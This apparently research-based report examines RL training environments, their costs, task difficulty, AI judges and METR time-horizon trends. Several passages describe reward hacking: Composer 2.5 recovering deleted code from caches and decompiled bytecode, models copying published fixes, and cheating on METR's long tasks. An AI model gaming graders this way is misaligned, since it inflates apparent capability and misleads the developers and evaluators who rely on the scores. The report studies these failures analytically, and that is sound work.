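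Most of that stability came from excluding tokens with extreme ratios, since GRPO with the same rule also trained stably. On SWE-bench Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0 percent of problems before training, 27.0 percent after GRPO with the rule, and 29.8 percent after the single-rollout method. The two methods differ by 14 problems out of 500. Zhipu AI used the single-rollout method to train GLM-5.2.

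### What a training environment contains

An environment gives the model something to act on, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a copy of a website, and tools to use there. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments in a 2026 article for Epoch AI's newsletter, based on information from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. They say an imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one, because repositories are relatively cheap to set up.

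| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A developer's contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

The hypothetical RL run from earlier, with about 10 million rollouts, would need 320,000 tasks if it used 32 rollouts per task and never repeated a task. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would cost $64 million to $640 million. By the earlier estimates, the chips for that run would cost about $410,000 with short rollouts and ten times as much with long ones. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to repeat tasks or generate them automatically.

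In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for buying fewer, better tasks. They estimate that a developer will use each task in five training runs, with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens per run. At $15 per million tokens, the compute costs $2,400 per task, so a developer that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task would waste much more on training. They work for Mechanize, which builds environments, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. If generating the tokens cost a third as much, the compute would cost $800 per task.

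The total market for environments is hard to measure. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, which covers much more than environments. Investors see room for growth, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one recent funding round.

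Barber and Denain's sources found it hard to manage task writers and check their work as production grew, so more money doesn't solve every supply problem. One researcher complained of many useless, buggy copies of websites. Quality control probably costs more for longer tasks, because the surest way to show that a task is possible is to have a second person solve it. If that takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, the check alone costs $4,000, twice the top of the usual price range for a task.

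### Making harder tasks as the model improves

Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves, because it learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed. Barber and Denain's sources wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested replacing a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent. Some tasks that are too hard at first are worth keeping for later, because the model may start to solve them after it has learned from easier ones.

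Cursor ran into this problem with Composer 2.5, which began to solve most of its training problems during RL. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

One of its methods is feature deletion. An agent gets a working codebase with many tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest working. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests determine the reward. The task is known to be possible because the feature used to exist, and a developer can make it harder by removing more code. But feature deletion covers only features that someone has already designed and tested, so it gives the model little practice at deciding what to build.

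GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 software environments from real bug reports and code changes in thousands of repositories. For terminal tasks, language models drafted the instructions, built the environments and wrote the tests, and another agent looked for errors and possible shortcuts. The developers made the set of search questions harder by removing any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

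Combining old tasks, as Motwani and colleagues did, can also make them useful again. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model trained first on individual mathematics problems and then on problems made by combining two of them. The second stage raised its score on the 2024 AIME by 9.7 percentage points.

Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would move away from automatically generated tasks within about a year. Cursor instead moved toward them, though its feature-deletion tasks use real codebases and so avoid some weaknesses of purely artificial tasks.

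### What a test suite leaves out

Tests can cover most of what matters in a short function, such as one that sorts a list, but a week-long project has many more possible situations to test. A function with three yes-or-no settings has eight combinations, which a developer can test one by one, while a program with 30 has about a billion. The project also has qualities that tests of its output can't measure well, including how the code is organized and how easy it will be to change later.

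Practical tasks can be much larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. In Cursor's own benchmark, which comes from its engineers' real work, the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median instruction has only 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. A vague request can have several good solutions, and a test written for one may reject the others.

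If the reward depends only on tests, two programs that pass get the same reward even if one is clear and the other is almost impossible to maintain. During Composer 2's training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor therefore added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Each addition corrects a problem the developer has noticed, but the model can still develop bad habits that nobody has thought to penalize.

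### When the model finds a shortcut

Composer 2.5 found ways to recover deleted code instead of rewriting it. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs, to reconstruct another company's programming interface.

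These are cases of reward hacking, even though the resulting code might be correct. Cursor found and diagnosed both with monitoring tools that use AI agents, and warned that large-scale RL requires increasing care. It didn't say how it changed the training afterward or how often such shortcuts occurred, so the two examples don't show whether monitoring catches most of them.

Feature deletion is especially vulnerable to reward hacking because the original solution once existed in the environment and may leave traces. Ordinary coding tasks have similar weaknesses. Barber and Denain's sources mentioned models that search for a published solution or look at later versions of the repository, which contain the fix. The sources said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

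Shortcuts may matter more on long tasks because honest successes are rarer. Suppose a model solves a short task honestly in 5 percent of rollouts and finds a shortcut that the grader wrongly rewards in another 0.5 percent. About 9 percent of the rewarded rollouts use the shortcut. If the honest pass rate on a longer task is only 0.1 percent and the shortcut is just as easy to find, about 83 percent of the rewarded rollouts use it. A grader error that hardly affects training on short tasks could therefore account for most of the rewarded rollouts on long ones.

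### Can AI judges keep up?

Some developers think that AI can solve the problem of checking work on long tasks. A language model can read code, follow a detailed grading guide and write new tests, and judging finished work is often easier than producing it. If AI judges improve along with the models they grade, rewards could cover much more of a long project than a fixed test suite does.

KLong, which trained on AI-written grading guides, provides some of the best evidence for this view. Liu and colleagues compared grading by the open model gpt-oss-120b using those guides with grading by OpenAI's o3-mini using PaperBench's usual guides, which the papers' authors wrote.

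| Model graded | Human-written guides, o3-mini | AI-written guides, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 60.7 |

Both methods ranked the models in the same order, but the models differ so much in ability that even a crude judge could rank them. RL needs finer distinctions because it compares several attempts by the same model. Scores were also higher with the AI-written guides, by 1.4 points for the weakest model, rising to 8.4 for the strongest. If the judge is too generous to work that looks sophisticated, training could teach a model to exploit that.

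The training result is more persuasive because RL raised KLong's PaperBench scores under the human-written grading guides. KLong had therefore learned more than how to score well with the judge used in training. However, both judges are language models and may miss the same mistakes.

GLM-5's developers judge responses to general requests with a combination of fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that generate an evaluation. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Reward models are more consistent than the language models but easier to exploit. For terminal tasks, the developers report that more than 90 percent of the generated environments could be built. An environment that runs can still have tests that accept a wrong solution.

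## Have time horizons grown because of reinforcement learning?

RL probably caused much of the growth in time horizons in 2024 and 2025. But the evidence is mostly about timing, and several other things changed in the same months. RL's contribution to growth in 2026 is harder to judge because base models were also improving quickly by then and METR's tasks had become too easy for the strongest models.

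### How METR builds the measure

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The tasks are self-contained, and people start them without the background knowledge a regular employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

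A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the 80 percent horizon, the length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

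METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, imply a β of about 0.6. With that value, the curve predicts that the model will complete about 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. If it made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would complete only 6 percent. The success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

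### Time Horizon 1.1 and after

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks made recent progress look faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

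The estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. The estimate for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57 percent to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent to about three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. It gives these horizons, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

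| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
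| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. It lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its regularization, which limits how closely the fitted curve follows the data.

METR now warns that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

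Errors in the human completion times affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain time estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

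### Cheating on the longest tasks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. At that rate, a measured success rate of 50 percent would correspond to a legitimate success rate of at most 42 percent. METR checks for reward hacking before it publishes a time horizon, so the published figures may already exclude some of these runs.

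The time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

If longer RL runs made models better at finding flaws in graders, RL would have caused some of the measured growth in time horizons, but that part would not reflect a greater ability to do long tasks.

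In early October, METR's data file had no time horizon for any model newer than Mythos Preview. METR published new evaluations on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the updated suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

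### Faster growth arrived with reasoning models

Epoch AI tested several curves on progress since 2023 by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on METR's time horizons, on a general capability index and on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models.

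The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests how well models write machine-learning code with only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up because developers haven't aimed RL at such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

The dates of the accelerations don't perfectly match the release of o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI looked for the points where progress changed speed and found a 90 percent acceleration in its index in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. The October date fits o1's release, but the April date is five months too early, although a date estimated from a few model releases could easily be off by that much.

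Horizon growth may also have accelerated partly because horizons are measured in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through much of that flat range in 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, so they could have risen sharply even if the models' underlying ability had grown at its usual pace.

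### OpenAI and Anthropic at different times

If RL caused the acceleration, each developer should have sped up when it adopted large-scale RL. In Nostalgebraist's comparison of capability scores, the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. These separate changes are better evidence for RL than a single industry-wide change would be, because a cause that reached the whole industry at once, such as better chips, should have affected both companies together.

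METR's horizons show a similar difference. The older figures here come from Time Horizon 1.1 and the later ones from the corrected data.

| Models compared | Months apart | Change in 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to o3 | 11 | 5 minutes to 2 hours | 2.4 months |
| OpenAI, o3 to GPT-5.4 | 11 | 2 to 5.7 hours | 7.3 months |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 to 4.9 hours | 3.9 months |
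| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 5 | 4.9 to 17.4 hours | 2.7 months |

OpenAI's horizon grew fastest up to o3, and Anthropic's grew fastest after November 2025. But each row depends on only two models, and the confidence intervals are wide. Ending OpenAI's second period at GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 would shorten its doubling time from 7.3 to about 5 months. Fithian's flat stretch covers most of OpenAI's growth up to o3, but it can't explain Anthropic's later acceleration, which happened entirely at horizons above 30 minutes.

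A stronger test would be whether models with more RL have longer horizons, and the case for RL looks weaker on that test. Grok 4, trained with about ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, had a horizon of 109 minutes in METR's original suite. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, had a horizon of 138 minutes. The tenfold increase in RL compute didn't put xAI far ahead, although xAI may have spent much of that compute on skills that METR doesn't test.

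In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) made the same point about the whole industry in August 2025. He had thought that much more RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and no model had made a very large jump. METR later revised its tasks, which made growth since 2024 look faster than that, but the revised results still don't show a sudden jump.

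### Other explanations

If better base models were lengthening horizons, horizons would rise as pretraining loss fell. Better base models can't explain OpenAI's progress up to o3, because o3's loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's but its horizon is about 24 times as long. They could explain much of its progress in 2026. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in about February, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest horizon, about 11 hours, is twice that of GPT-5.4, which came three months earlier. Better pretraining may also have contributed to Anthropic's late acceleration.

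If longer reasoning caused the growth, a model's horizon should shrink when it gets fewer tokens, and an older model's horizon should grow when it gets more. The WeirdML result counts slightly against longer reasoning as the full explanation, since a model can reason at length before each of its five submissions. Timing doesn't show whether longer reasoning or RL caused the growth because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier RL, more inference compute and reasoning before answering all arrived within a few months of one another.

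Better agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its turns, should lengthen the horizons of old models as well as new ones. When METR ran five models on its original tasks with two agent programs, the horizons changed by up to about 35 percent. GPT-4o did better with the older program and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newer one. These differences are far too small to explain growth from minutes to hours, but METR compared only two fairly general programs, and software designed around a particular model might help more.

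Developers may also have trained on tasks that resemble METR's. If so, horizons should grow much faster than performance on unfamiliar work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 samples in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025, and that the samples' topics are public. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even without meaning to. If that training used RL, the longer horizon would still be an effect of RL, but it would be weak evidence of ability on long tasks in general.

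OpenAI's work provides some evidence that the gains aren't limited to METR's topics. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The agents therefore completed a larger share of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

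If AI help with research explains the growth, progress should keep accelerating as agents improve, especially at companies that use the best ones. This is a poor explanation for 2024, because even models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Only later models seem to have sped developers up. By September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, though it expected overall progress to grow less than the amount of code and the number of experiments. A METR study from November suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. AI help could therefore explain part of the growth in 2026, including growth from better RL methods that AI helped develop.

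### The slowdown forecast for 2026 or 2027

When METR published Time Horizon 1.1, some observers predicted that horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months instead of every three and a half, because RL would become too large a share of compute to keep growing so quickly. Even if growth then slowed, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one.

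Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. At the slower pace, the horizon would grow from there to about 8 hours by April 2026 and 18 hours by the end of the year. At the faster pace, it would reach 13 and 64 hours by those dates. Mythos Preview's measured horizon in April was 17.4 hours, roughly the slower pace's projection for December. Even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 8.5 hours, is slightly above the slower pace's projection for April.

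Other forecasts also proved too low. In January, Cotra expected the longest 50 percent horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that Opus 4.6 already made her software forecasts look much too conservative, though she didn't take the model's 12-hour horizon literally.

At first, 80 percent horizons grew less than 50 percent horizons. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only 43 percent longer than Opus 4.5's, while its 50 percent horizon was almost two and a half times as long. Mythos Preview then reached an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, more than twice the previous best. A forecaster looking only at the 80 percent figures in March could reasonably have thought the slowdown had begun.

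Later models are easier to compare on Epoch AI's index, which gives lower scores than Anthropic's version of it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by June 2026, scored 162, a rise of about 13 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The predicted slowdown therefore hasn't appeared on this index, although the forecast also covered 2027.

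Continued growth doesn't prove that RL is still driving it. Developers may have found ways to get more from each unit of RL compute, or they may have had more room to scale RL than outsiders thought. Or RL's contribution may have shrunk as predicted while better base models made up the difference, which would fit the sharp fall in pretraining loss.

### RL compute on one base model

METR's data can't separate these possibilities because METR tests finished models. Between releases, developers usually change the base model, the training tasks and the RL method as well as the amount of RL compute, which the leading developers don't publish. Even GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same pretraining loss, differ in more than their RL compute.

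A developer could test the effect directly by saving copies of one model after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 percent of an RL run and measuring the time horizon of each. All the copies would use the same agent software, and the test tasks would have to be unlike those in the run. Testing each copy with a fixed token limit and again with a generous one would show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning.

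This wouldn't require a new training run, but METR says an evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, much of it spent fixing software and reviewing suspected reward hacks. The larger difficulty is that METR already considered the 1.1 suite nearly saturated in early 2026. If the copies with the most RL completed nearly every task, the suite couldn't measure how much further their horizons had grown.

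### Work without an automatic check

METR's tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and they rarely involve other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic scoring.

The newest models show the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff rated none of the evaluations clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

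One would expect this gap if RL with automatic checks had caused much of the progress. But pretraining on large amounts of code could produce a similar gap, and METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, though with very different horizons.

In OpenAI's October figures, agents still completed slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, months after METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. The type of work mattered as much as its length. By OpenAI's estimates, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code that serves models to users.

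The difference is much larger at 80 percent success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used capability scores to estimate what METR's horizons would be for recent models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

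Naam compares an extrapolation from one set of tasks with measurements on another, so the figures don't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. The 80 percent threshold can also exaggerate the difference. If a fifth of real assignments need a permission the agent doesn't have, or a decision only a colleague can make, no agent will complete more than 80 percent of them alone, however short the assignments are.
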